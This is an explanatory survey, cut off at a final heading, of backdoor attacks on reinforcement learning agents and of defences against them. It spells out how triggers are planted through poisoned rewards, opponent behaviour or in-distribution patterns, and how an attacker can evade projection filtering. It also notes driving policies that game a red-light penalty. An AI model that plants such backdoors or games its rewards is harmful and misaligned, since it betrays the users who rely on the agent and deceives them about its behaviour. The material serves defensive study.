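# Defending backdoored reinforcement learning agents: repairing the existing policy or training a new one

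## What is a backdoored reinforcement learning agent, and what can its user do about it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program acts and receives points for good results, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more points the next time. Engineers use the method for game-playing programs, robots, driving and the control of communication networks. A backdoored agent is a program of this kind with a hidden fault that somebody added on purpose. It works well in ordinary use but misbehaves when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears. The fault mostly threatens people who did not train the agent themselves. Training takes a lot of data and tuning, so many users download a finished agent or pay someone else to make one, and they have no simple way to look inside it.

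### Agents, policies and returns

In the Atari game Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a ball in play, and the ball knocks out bricks. The program that moves the paddle is the agent, and the game is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (the last few frames of the screen), takes an action (such as moving left, moving right or staying still) and gets a reward, which might be 1 when a brick breaks and 0 otherwise. The policy is the function that maps observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and numbers in the network called weights determine what it does.

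Training aims for a high return, which is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, bricks that break after 10, 30 and 50 steps contribute 0.90 + 0.74 + 0.61, or about 2.25. A value function V(s) gives the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) gives the return it can expect if it takes action a first and then follows its policy. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the action's advantage, or how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Many training algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

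An agent's return adds up rewards over many steps, so an action that looks good when chosen can still greatly reduce the return. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example. Going left from the starting state yields a reward of 0 at first and 1 at every later step, for a return of γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. Going right yields 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. An attacker who makes the agent go right by showing a trigger once, at the first step, cuts its return from 99 to 1, even though its reward at that step rises from 0 to 1.

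### How a backdoor gets in

The standard early demonstration is *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), which uses poisoning, or tampering with the data a policy learns from. The attacker can alter what passes between the agent and the environment during training but cannot change the network's architecture or the learning algorithm. On a small number of steps, the attacker stamps a 3-by-3-pixel patch on the top left corner of the latest frame, in a shade that stands out from the background. The attacker then replaces the reward with +1 if the agent takes a chosen target action and −1 if it takes any other.

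Suppose the target action is "stay still". Staying still now has a high advantage whenever the patch is on the screen, so the ordinary update rule makes the agent more likely to choose it there. The −1 matters because, if every action in a stamped frame earned a reward of +1, the stamped state would have a high value and no single action would stand out. In the stronger version of the attack, which applies when the user has outsourced training, the attacker also overrides the agent's choices, forcing the target action on half of the stamped steps and some other action on the rest. In the weaker version, the user runs the training and the attacker controls only the observations and rewards from the environment.

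An attacker can backdoor an agent by altering very little of its training data. Kiourti and colleagues stamped a patch on 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. On clean frames, their backdoored Breakout agents lasted between 621 and 741 steps on average before losing a life, against 613 for a normally trained agent, so ordinary play did not reveal the backdoor. With the patch held on the screen, they lost a life after 20 to 26 steps, while the normal agent lasted 723. The ball takes roughly twenty steps between two hits of the paddle, so the triggered agent in effect misses the next ball.

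There are other ways to plant a backdoor. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, treated the good and the bad behaviour as two tasks and trained one network on both. For Atari Boxing, they ran eight clean copies of the game alongside two with a greyed-out corner and the reward reversed. The resulting agent averaged 52 points in clean games and −60 in triggered ones. An attacker can also add a backdoor after training. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, cite InfrectroRL, an attack that edits the weights of a finished policy and needs no data. A user who has audited the whole training run may therefore still download a backdoored file.

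### Three kinds of trigger

A patch in the observation, as in *TrojDRL*, changes only what the agent perceives. The game's ball and paddle stay where they were, and the game continues from its true state after the agent acts on the altered observation. Bharti and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives normally until somebody puts a special sticker within view of its camera.

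A trigger can also be another agent's actions. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, built this kind of backdoor into agents for simulated two-player contests, such as sumo wrestling and races to a finish line. They argue that a real-world attacker often cannot edit a victim's observations but can take part in the same scene, for instance by driving another car. They first trained a policy to lose as fast as possible, then wrote a simple switch, "lose if triggered, otherwise play to win", and recorded its games. A user could easily spot such a switch in a program, so they trained a single neural network to imitate the recorded games, which hid the switch in the weights. They gave the network memory so that the victim would keep losing after the trigger ended.

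Their trigger was an opponent who stands still for a short while. In a race between four-legged robots, the victim won 49.9% of games without the trigger and 23.8% with it. In the humanoid version, its win rate fell from 47.1% to 9.9%, mostly because more games ended in ties. Without the trigger, three of the four victims won about as often as a benign agent, which helped hide the backdoor, but the sumo wrestler won 28.1% of its games, compared with 35.5% for a benign agent.

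The third kind is the in-distribution trigger, which Ashcraft and Karra define as one that lies within Ω, the set of all observations the environment can generate without tampering. A greyed-out corner lies outside Ω. Their example is a grid world where the agent must reach a green square without stepping into lava. The trigger is a row of lava squares that forms a cross or a T with the main river of lava, an arrangement the game allows. Their agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 clean episodes and walked into the lava pattern in 94 of 100 triggered ones. Defences that look for anomalies have little to detect in such cases. In the experiments of *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), a trigger of this sort passed through a filter that removed a simple patch. In-distribution triggers also make it harder to guarantee a clean environment, one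 in which the defender can be sure that no trigger appears, because they can occur even when nobody has tampered with the environment.

These kinds overlap, and papers classify them differently. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) divides attacks into perturbation-based ones, which alter the observation, and adversary-agent ones, which work through an opponent. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by duration into instant triggers, which take a single step, and sequential triggers, which spread a series of observations or moves over several steps. Duration often matters more to a defender, because a filter that examines one observation at a time can miss a pattern that only appears across many.

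### Clean return and triggered return

An attacker who wants people to adopt a backdoored policy needs it to pass their tests. Kiourti and colleagues require the policy's expected return to be within a small margin of a normally trained policy's when the trigger is absent, and as far below it as possible when the trigger is present. They also require the normal policy to do about equally well with or without the trigger. If a grey patch made every Breakout agent play badly, that would be a general weakness of such agents rather than a planted backdoor.

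A backdoored policy differs from cruder sabotage because it still earns a good return in clean runs. Poisoning can also make a policy bad all the time, but a user can find that out in the first test runs. Judging a defence against a backdoor therefore requires both the clean and the triggered return. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) measured both for backdoored Breakout policies before and after treatment. Untreated, the policies averaged 298 points in clean games and 8 in triggered ones. After some further training in a clean environment, they averaged 317 and 10.6. Anyone who saw only the 317 would think the agent was cured and slightly improved. A defence that filters each observation before the policy receives it gave 142 and 140, which is a large improvement in triggered games but a loss of about half the clean score.

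Triggered returns from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on how often the trigger appears. In the *BIRD* tests, it was present in every state. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presented the trigger at each step with a fixed probability, which gives the agent time to recover.

Return doesn't capture every harm, either. Yu and colleagues warn that rewards may look normal while a backdoor is active. This could happen with agents that must respect safety limits, whose designers track a cost alongside the reward. On one task in *PNAct* (2025), a baseline agent trained with the common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) earned a reward of about 32 at a cost of 66, and one trained with PPO-Lag, a version that takes the limits into account, earned 15 at a cost of 32. A backdoor that made the second agent behave like the first would roughly double both its return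 and its cost. A defender of such an agent therefore has to measure its cost as well as its return when the trigger is present.

### What the user can do

A user with a suspect policy can leave its weights unchanged and add a defence that changes the observations going in or checks and replaces the actions coming out. Yu and colleagues call such a defence retraining-free, and Chen and colleagues, in *Plan2Cleanse*, call it a "test-time method". Alternatively, the user can fine-tune the policy, training it further from its present weights in the hope of erasing the backdoor, or discard it and train a new policy from random weights. These options differ considerably in the resources they need, and so do defences of the same type.

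| Approach | Access to the suspect policy | Environment | Reward signal | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining-free: projection, Bharti and colleagues | Inputs and outputs | Clean, for some episodes | Not needed | One matrix decomposition, then a projection at each step |
| Retraining-free: BehaviorGuard, Yu and colleagues | Action probabilities | Clean runs or logs for calibration | Not needed | A score at each step |
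| Retraining-free: PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang | Inputs and outputs | Clean | Needed to fit the detector | Training a separate statistical model |
| Retraining-free: Plan2Cleanse, Chen and colleagues | Inputs and outputs | Simulator, possibly poisoned | Needed | Search through simulated futures |
| Fine-tuning: BIRD, Chen and colleagues | Weights and value network | Clean | Needed | Trigger search and further training |
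| Fine-tuning: SHINE, Yuan and colleagues | Weights | The one where the agent operates, trigger included | Needed | Trigger search and further training |
| Training from scratch | None | Clean, throughout training | Needed | A full training run |

Users without access to an agent's weights cannot fine-tune it. If a vendor offers the agent only through an interface that accepts observations and returns actions, the user can wrap or replace the agent but cannot alter it.

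Whether the user can get a clean environment is more disputed. Bharti and colleagues consider this realistic in many applications. In their example, an owner who distrusts a driving policy can test the car for a few days in an enclosed facility. Yuan and colleagues reply that a policy's user often can't build a faithful simulator of roads and traffic, so a specialised third party has to supply it, and attackers can get into it too once it is released. They therefore designed SHINE to work in the environment that the attacker also uses. SHINE works only after an attack has happened, because it looks for the trigger in records of the agent's failures. In their tests, about 20 failed episodes were enough.

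If clean environments are as scarce as Yuan and colleagues say, that also counts against training from scratch. The projection defence needs a clean environment for a limited number of episodes, whereas a new policy needs one for its entire training, along with a reward signal that nobody has tampered with. However, training from scratch does not rely on the suspect weights, so the user does not have to find a hidden trigger.

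Papers in this literature use "retraining" to mean either training a new policy or fine-tuning the existing one, which causes a good deal of confusion. Bharti and colleagues mean the first when they assume a user who lacks the resources to "re-train a good policy". Chen and colleagues, in *BIRD*, also assume too little computing power to train from scratch, but they use "retraining" for fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues, in *SHINE*, call their own fine-tuning step a "policy retraining algorithm". Yu and colleagues describe both methods as "expensive policy retraining", although neither requires the user to train a new policy, which Bharti's user lacks the resources to do.

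From here on, fine-tuning means further training from the suspect weights, and training from scratch means starting from random weights. "Direct retraining" refers only to a baseline, which in *SHINE* means running PPO on the suspect agent in its operating environment without any information about the trigger. This is a form of fine-tuning, so a poor score for it is not evidence of how a policy trained from scratch would perform.

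## Why might a defender be unable to train a clean policy?

Most defences against backdoored policies are based on the assumption that the user cannot train a new policy from scratch. This matters because a user who can replace a suspect policy has much less need of a defence. Different users could face different obstacles to training a new one, such as a shortage of computing power or a deadline.

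### What the defence papers assume

Bharti and colleagues make the broadest claim, describing the resources for training good policies as "increasingly restricted to large corporations or nation states" and imagining that many future users will have to accept whatever policy they can download. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* considers a user like the owner of a self-driving car, who "cannot afford to retrain the driving agent" and cannot run heavy computations on the road. Yu and colleagues assume that the defender lacks the resources to retrain, and say this assumption makes their method more practical.

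In *BIRD*, Chen and colleagues rule out a full training run but let the defender fine-tune the policy in a clean environment. The defender in *PolicyCleanse* (2022), a defence for two-player contests, controls the suspect agent and can see the environment's observations, transitions and rewards. Reinforcement learning needs little else, so only a lack of compute, time or know-how could keep these two defenders from training a new policy.

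In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues instead restrict the defender's access by hiding the weights, as do Guo and Huang. That rules out fine-tuning but not training from scratch. In all these papers, the limit on the defender is assumed rather than measured, so it is worth checking against what training actually requires.

### Compute and experience

Some policies take so much compute to train that hardly anyone who downloads one could repeat the training. OpenAI Five, an agent for the team video game Dota 2, is a well-documented example. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a ten-month training run that used up to 1,536 GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation in training neural networks, for weight updates alone. The run took 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations. One petaflop/s-day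 is a day of calculation at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The team then trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. It took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about 20% of the original's resources, and won over 98% of its games against the original. Rerun needed fewer resources because it used the final game version, network and training settings from the start, whereas the developers had changed these more than twenty times during the first run. A defender who has the supplier's complete recipe is in a similar position to the Rerun team, but one who has only the weights may also have to repeat some of the search for a recipe that works.

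More recent runs are smaller. Training *SONIC* (2025), a controller that makes a humanoid robot copy human movements, took 128 GPUs seven days, or about 21,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $65,000, which is too much for a hobbyist but not for a medium-sized company. For Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports using 16 H100 GPUs for a week, plus four for four days to train a supporting network, or about 3,100 GPU-hours in total. The main run used roughly 1/500 as much compute as an earlier attempt that had not reached the level of top humans. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid needed only four GPUs for a week to train an agent that beat the best human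 players of an online strategy game.

The compute needed to match an existing policy can also fall quickly. In *SuperMimic*, Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026) overtook SONIC's released controller after three hours of training on one H100. They trained a neural network to predict how the robot moves, then used calculus on that network to work out how each change to the policy would affect the return, which is far more efficient than trial and error. On 129,514 test motions, their policy failed 25 times, against 179 for SONIC. The two teams used different GPUs and different amounts of data, but Liao and colleagues argue that this cannot explain a gap of more than a thousandfold in GPU-hours. Recent evidence from games and robot control suggests that the first policy to master a hard task is often very expensive to train, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that only states and giant companies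 can train good policies.

Compute is only useful if the agent has an environment to train in. The Stratego agent took 208 billion steps in its environment. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two driving policies for eight to ten days each on a single GPU. One gathered the equivalent of 57 years of driving and the other 630 years. Bharti's car owner has only a few days on an enclosed track, and three days of driving is about 1/7,000 of 57 years. A defender therefore needs a fast simulator to train a policy by these methods.

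### Rewards, tuning and missing data

Someone also has to specify what the agent is rewarded for, and mistakes here can produce a bad policy even without an attacker. Sisask and colleagues based their work on Gigaflow, an earlier driving system with strong published results. Like Gigaflow, their system used self-play, in which copies of the policy drive the cars in the simulation and learn from one another. On one set of routes in the CARLA driving simulator, their policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Their work was not an exact replication, since their networks were about a tenth of the size and they trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy the system. Even so, they traced several failures to the rewards.

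The team had represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line, which caused about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike the team's rule, penalises a car that has passed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The policies also often ran stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from yield signs and the team had chosen not to reward stopping at them. A user who replaces a suspect driving policy could therefore remove the attacker's backdoor but end up with a policy that drives more dangerously.

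Tuning adds to the compute needed to train a new policy. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025), training a single Atari policy takes 27 hours on an H100, but the whole project used more than 15,000 GPU-hours. Much of that went to covering 57 games with three runs each, which a defender with one agent would not need. Comparing network designs and settings still took about 5,000 GPU-hours. A defender can skip this work if somebody has published a recipe that suits the task. Such recipes usually exist for standard benchmarks, but often not for a company's own application.

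Some policies also depend on recordings that the supplier keeps private. SONIC's developers had 611 hours of human motion, of which about 265 are public. Liao and colleagues trained on only the public recordings and still did better, so a defender can sometimes manage with less than half of the data. If the supplier had released none of it, Liao and colleagues would have had to find or record a substitute.

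### Simulators and query-only access

Yuan and colleagues worry about simulators that have been tampered with, but a simulator can also be wrong without any tampering. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, until the team added a limit on tyre friction. Their policies also made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training included random variation in how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration.

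Chen and colleagues, in *Plan2Cleanse*, are more optimistic about access to simulators. They note that developers of safety-critical systems already test policies in simulation, and that digital twins (detailed software models of a particular machine or network) are becoming more common. Their own defence looks only a short way ahead, and they say it can tolerate a moderately inaccurate simulator. Training may need a more accurate one, because over billions of steps a learning algorithm has many chances to find an error that brings in reward, as the cars that drove around the red line did. A user might therefore have a simulator that is accurate enough to check a policy but not to train a good one.

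A user who can only query the vendor's policy can still train a replacement if they have an environment and a reward. They could also train a new network to imitate the vendor's answers, but the training data would then come from the suspect policy. A contract or technical design that ties the product to the vendor's agent can prevent replacement, however much compute the user has.

### When the agent is already in service

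OpenAI had the money to train its Dota agent from scratch, and eventually did, but it did not always have the time. Eight days before the match against the world champions, the team had to move to a new version of the game, and a fresh run would have taken months. Instead, they used a method they called surgery, which transfers the old network's skills to a changed network or game so that training can continue. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of the twenty or so major changes would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40.

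A defender who discovers a possible backdoor in a working agent has to decide what to do until a replacement is ready. They can take the agent out of service, hand control to a person or a simpler program, or keep using the agent. The replacement must be tested as well as trained, and for a car or an industrial robot the testing may take longer than the training. A defence that wraps the old policy can be useful during this period, even if the defender plans to replace it.

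### How long do the benchmark agents take to train?

Researchers test most of these defences on Atari games and on robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. Yu and colleagues, for example, used four Atari games, three two-player MuJoCo contests and some cooperative tasks. If such agents take little compute to train, users could easily replace the policies studied in these experiments.

With the ordinary Atari emulator, training takes days. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) reports an average of about 150 hours per run on a V100, an older data-centre GPU, and attributes most of this to the game engine, which runs on the computer's main processor while the GPU sits idle. *ADDQ* (2025) reports shorter times for Atari and MuJoCo with standard software. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) removes the game-engine bottleneck by rewriting more than 45 of the games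 to run on the GPU, thousands of copies at a time. An agent that learns from the screen can now finish 100 million steps in under an hour. That is more than the 80 million training states Kiourti and colleagues used for their backdoored Atari agents.

Robot simulators have also become faster. On a set of simulated manipulation tasks, *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) lists training speeds of about 76,000 to 140,000 steps per second on one A100, or 12 to 22 minutes for 100 million steps. *FastTD3* (2025) and *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Amazon FAR, 2025) combined parallel simulation with algorithms that reuse old experience, and transferred the resulting policies to real humanoid robots. *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) trained policies even faster with a learned model of the robot, though so far only in simulation.

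| Task | Hardware | Training time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 80 million frames, ordinary emulator | V100 or A100 | Under 48 hours | *ADDQ* |
| Atari, 200 million frames, ordinary emulator | One H100 | 27 hours | *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* |
| Rewritten Atari games, 100 million steps | One A100 | Under 1 hour | Delfosse and colleagues |
| MuJoCo Humanoid, 10 million steps | V100 or A100 | Under 36 hours | *ADDQ* |
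| A range of HumanoidBench tasks | One A100 | Under 3 hours | *FastTD3* |
| Humanoid walking | One RTX 4090, a gaming GPU | 15 minutes | Amazon FAR |
| Humanoid walking on rough ground | One H100 | 2.5 minutes, plus start-up | Bohlinger and Peters |

The rewritten Atari games are close copies, but Delfosse and colleagues warn that small differences between simulators prevent a policy trained in one from working directly in another, so a defender whose agent plays the original version may still need a day or more. The fast MuJoCo results are for single robots, whereas the contests in the backdoor papers require an agent to learn against an opponent, which could take considerably longer. The reported training times also exclude the time spent developing the methods.

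A defender with one good GPU and a trustworthy copy of the game can train a replacement Atari agent in an hour to a week, so the assumption that they lack the resources to do so is wrong in that setting. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* reports that the projection defence of Bharti and colleagues ran for several days on Breakout, longer than it had taken to train the agent.

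Cheap tasks are still a reasonable stand-in, because testing a defence properly requires training many clean and backdoored policies, and nobody could do that with an agent as expensive as OpenAI Five. But the argument for the defence concerns large policies that the user could not replace, and a good result on Breakout is evidence only about a small, replaceable policy. Researchers still have to show that the defence works, and is affordable, at the larger scale. Papers that test on cheap tasks could also include a policy trained from scratch as a baseline, to show what the defence saves.

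### Cannot, cannot in time, or not worth it

Users who "cannot retrain" are in different situations that call for different responses. Some lack something essential, such as a usable simulator, a workable reward, private data or permission to replace the agent. More GPUs will not help them much, and if they want to keep using an agent, they need a defence for the one they have. A few others would need a training run so large that they could never pay for it.

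Users who cannot retrain in time need to reduce the risk only for the days or months until a new policy is ready, so a defence that is too slow or clumsy for permanent use may be good enough. Faster training makes this group smaller. When a walking robot can be trained in fifteen minutes, training time does not justify keeping a suspect policy running, although the testing that follows might.

The remaining users could train a new policy but may reasonably decide not to. Let p be the probability that somebody sets off a backdoor during the rest of the agent's service, q the same probability for a newly trained policy, L the loss if it happens, and C the full cost of the new policy, including staff time, testing and any drop in performance. If the only alternative is to leave the agent as it is, new training is worth its cost when

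(p − q) × L > C.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1%, q is 0.1% and L is $1 million. New training is then worth up to $9,000. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would pay for the compute to train the Generals.io agent (about $2,000) but not SONIC (about $65,000), and a few weeks of an engineer's time could cost the full $9,000. For an agent that only plays games, with perhaps $1,000 at stake, the limit would be $9.

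If a defence is available, the user should compare the new policy with the defended agent. If a wrapper costing $100 cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%, switching to a new policy would avert only a further $1,000 of expected loss, and even the Generals.io run would no longer be worth its cost. However, the user cannot observe that 0.2% directly and has to infer it from how the defence performed against other people's triggers.

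## How does projecting observations onto a safe subspace disarm a trigger, and what is proved about it?

Testing a defence against known triggers doesn't show whether it works against unknown ones, so Bharti and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would cover every trigger of a certain kind, including those not yet invented. Their defence, which they call sanitisation, filters each observation before the policy receives it and keeps only the kinds of variation that occur in clean runs. If a trigger consists entirely of other kinds of variation, the filter removes it and the policy acts as if the trigger were absent, although the hidden behaviour remains in the weights.

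### The algorithm

An observation is a list of D numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with D dimensions. In the version of Breakout that Bharti and colleagues used, an observation consists of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, which gives D = 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224. Clean observations do not fill this space, because some pixels never change and others change together, such as those at the two ends of the paddle. The defence learns from clean runs which directions the observations vary in:

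1. The user runs the suspect policy for n episodes in a clean environment and saves one observation from each: s₁, s₂, …, sₙ.
2. The user computes the covariance matrix Σₙ = (s₁s₁ᵀ + … + sₙsₙᵀ)/n, a D-by-D table of how strongly each pair of numbers varies together.
3. The user finds the eigenvectors of this matrix. These are perpendicular directions in observation space, and each has an eigenvalue that gives the variance of the saved observations along it. The d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the estimated safe subspace.
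4. During operation, a wrapper replaces each observation with its projection, which is the nearest point in the safe subspace, and passes that to the unchanged policy.

The formula in step 2 assumes that observations average zero, which real ones rarely do. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), a version of the defence for programs that control mobile networks, therefore subtracts the average clean observation before projecting and adds it back afterwards. Step 1 takes only one observation per episode because the proof needs independent samples, and neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical. Bharti and colleagues found that about twice as many correlated samples also worked in practice.

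The setup takes on the order of D³ operations, and each projection takes on the order of D². For Breakout, that is about 2 × 10¹³ operations once and 800 million at every step. Uddin and colleagues use fewer operations per step by multiplying the observation by the d saved directions and then converting back, which takes about 2Dd operations. With their D of 160 and d of 20, this is a quarter of D². The method would not help in Breakout, where Bharti and colleagues kept about 20,000 directions, so 2Dd is larger than D².

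### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a robot has two speed readings, x from its motor and y from a wheel sensor, each measured relative to its average. In clean runs, y is always half of x. The user saves four clean observations: (2, 1), (−2, −1), (4, 2) and (−4, −2). The average of x² is 10, the average of xy is 5 and the average of y² is 2.5, so the covariance matrix has rows (10, 5) and (5, 2.5). One eigenvector points along (2, 1), with an eigenvalue of 12.5. The other points along (−1, 2), with an eigenvalue of 0, because the clean observations never vary in that direction. With d = 1, the safe subspace is the line through (2, 1), and the projection of any observation (x, y) is (2x + y)/5 times (2, 1).

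An attacker now adds the trigger (−3, 6) to the observation (2, 1). The robot therefore observes (−1, 7), which never occurs in a clean run, so the attacker could have trained the policy to do anything there without affecting its normal behaviour. Projecting (−1, 7) onto the safe subspace gives (−2 + 7)/5 = 1 times (2, 1), which is the original observation. The projection removes the trigger because the trigger is perpendicular to the safe subspace.

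The same formula shows two ways the defence can go wrong. If the wheel sensor is slightly noisy, a clean observation might be (1.9, 1.2), which also projects to (2, 1), so the policy loses a little real information. A trigger that isn't perpendicular to the safe subspace is a more serious problem. If the attacker adds (0, 5), the sensors report (2, 6), which projects to (4, 2). The policy then receives a normal observation for a robot moving at a different speed. Uddin and colleagues point out that any linear projection onto the safe subspace leaves the part of a trigger inside that subspace unchanged.

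### The defence in the toy problem

In the toy problem described earlier, a single trigger makes the agent go right instead of left and cuts its return from 99 to 1. Bharti and colleagues place the problem's states in a plane. Every state the agent can reach in clean runs lies on the horizontal axis, which is the safe subspace. The attacker has taught the policy to go right at a point directly above the start.

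At the first step, the attacker shifts the agent's observation upwards to that point, and the agent goes right. A monitor that tracked only immediate rewards would have recorded an improvement, but the agent can earn no more reward, and the attacker doesn't need to intervene again.

The projection returns the shifted observation to its starting point, so the agent goes left. The defence does not need to detect the trigger, check whether the action is harmful or use any information about rewards.

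### What the proof assumes

The paper treats an observation as the complete state of the environment. Let E be the true safe subspace, which the user would find with unlimited clean data, and let P be the projection onto E. Let E⊥ be the orthogonal complement of E, which contains all directions perpendicular to E. The proof rests on three assumptions.

**The part of a clean observation outside E is bounded.** For some constant C₀, every clean observation s satisfies ‖s − Ps‖ ≤ C₀, where ‖·‖ means length. This is usually realistic, because pixels and most sensor readings have a limited range. An attacker can still plant a backdoor beyond the bound, where clean runs never reach. Bharti and colleagues also assume that clean observations are sub-Gaussian with parameter K, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve. They need this to estimate the covariance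 from a sample.

**The policy is Lipschitz.** For any two observations s and s′,

‖π(s) − π(s′)‖₁ ≤ L‖s − s′‖,

where π(s) is the list of action probabilities and the left-hand side adds up how much they change. A policy that switches from always going left to always going right changes this sum by 2, so with L = 0.5 the two observations must be at least 4 apart. The condition prevents an attacker from using a tiny trigger. It also protects the user, because projection shifts clean observations slightly and the policy must not react wildly to that.

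Bharti and colleagues consider this condition reasonable for neural networks trained by gradient descent. However, L can be very large, and the attacker, who trains the network, has no reason to keep it small. A policy that always takes its highest-scoring action can also break the condition, because it may choose different actions for two almost identical observations.

**Every trigger f lies entirely in E⊥, the set of vectors perpendicular to E.** The attacker may choose a different f at each step, based on everything that has happened so far. The average length of the altered observation, ‖s + f‖, must be at most a fixed bound B.

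The guarantee depends mainly on this last assumption. It lets the attacker choose when the trigger appears but restricts the trigger's direction, and a user who doesn't know the trigger cannot check whether the assumption holds. An attacker who knows about the defence would choose a trigger inside E, as *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* later did with a missing brick in Breakout.

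### The theorem

Let V* be the best return that any policy can expect in the clean environment, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Let V₃ be the return that the sanitised policy can expect while the attacker uses the trigger. Let ρ be the sum of the D − d discarded eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix Σ, and let g be the eigengap, the smallest eigenvalue kept minus the largest one discarded. The paper's main result, Theorem 4, says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

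V* − V₃ ≤ L√ρ/(1 − γ)² + ε,

provided that the eigengap is above zero and the number of clean samples satisfies

n ≥ C · d · B²L²K⁴‖Σ‖² · (D + log(2/δ)) / (g²(1 − γ)⁴ε²).

Here C is a fixed constant, ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue, and the user chooses the estimation error ε and the failure probability δ. The term with ρ is the approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data because the projection discards some real variation. This error is zero if clean observations never vary outside E. The user can make ε as small as desired by collecting more samples.

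### The proof

The proof changes one thing at a time. Let V₀ be the suspect policy's return in the clean environment, V₁ its return there with the exact projection P, and V₂ its return with P when the attacker uses the trigger. V₃ differs from V₂ only in using the estimated projection Pₙ. The paper assumes that the suspect policy is optimal in clean runs, so V* = V₀, and

V* − V₃ = (V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + (V₂ − V₃).

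The analysis of the loss from projection, V₀ − V₁, uses the performance difference lemma, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) credits to Kakade and Langford. By this lemma, the difference between two policies' expected returns is the expected discounted sum of the advantages of one policy's actions, computed with the other policy's value function. Each advantage is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one, so the values of all states after the first cancel in the sum. This leaves the first policy's return minus the second policy's value at the starting state. If the average advantage is 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the returns differ by 0.01/(1 − γ) = 1.

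Projection moves a clean observation s by ‖s − Ps‖, so the Lipschitz condition limits the change in action probabilities to L‖s − Ps‖. The average of ‖s − Ps‖² over clean observations is ρ, the variance in the discarded directions, so the average of ‖s − Ps‖ is at most √ρ. A wrong action can reduce the return by at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return, and the lemma adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ) because errors can occur at every step. Multiplying these gives a bound of L√ρ/(1 − γ)².

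The loss from the trigger, V₁ − V₂, is zero. A projection is linear, so P(s + f) = Ps + Pf, and Pf = 0 because f is perpendicular to E. The policy therefore receives the same input with or without the trigger. This holds at every step and for every history, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing when to use the trigger.

The **loss from estimation, V₂ − V₃,** arises because the user has only the estimate Pₙ. The estimated subspace may be slightly tilted, so that part of the trigger survives the projection. If a one-dimensional safe subspace tilts by about 6 degrees, whose sine is 0.1, a trigger of length 255 leaves a residue of 25.5. Bharti and colleagues show that the loss is at most BL‖P − Pₙ‖/(1 − γ)², again using the performance difference lemma, in a form that allows triggers to depend on the past.

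The proof then bounds the tilt using a result from *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014), which limits the tilt to a multiple of the error in the covariance matrix divided by the eigengap. A two-dimensional example in that paper has true eigenvalues of 3 and 1, a gap of 2, so it takes an error of 0.2 in the matrix to tilt the main direction by an angle with a sine of 0.1. If the eigenvalues were 3 and 2.9, an error of 0.01 could tilt it as much. When clean observations vary almost equally in two directions, a small sample can easily confuse them, which is why g is in the denominator of the sample requirement.

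The error in the covariance matrix shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving ε takes four times as many samples. For the same reason, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the loss becomes 1/(1 − γ)⁴ in the number of samples required.

### How many samples does the guarantee need?

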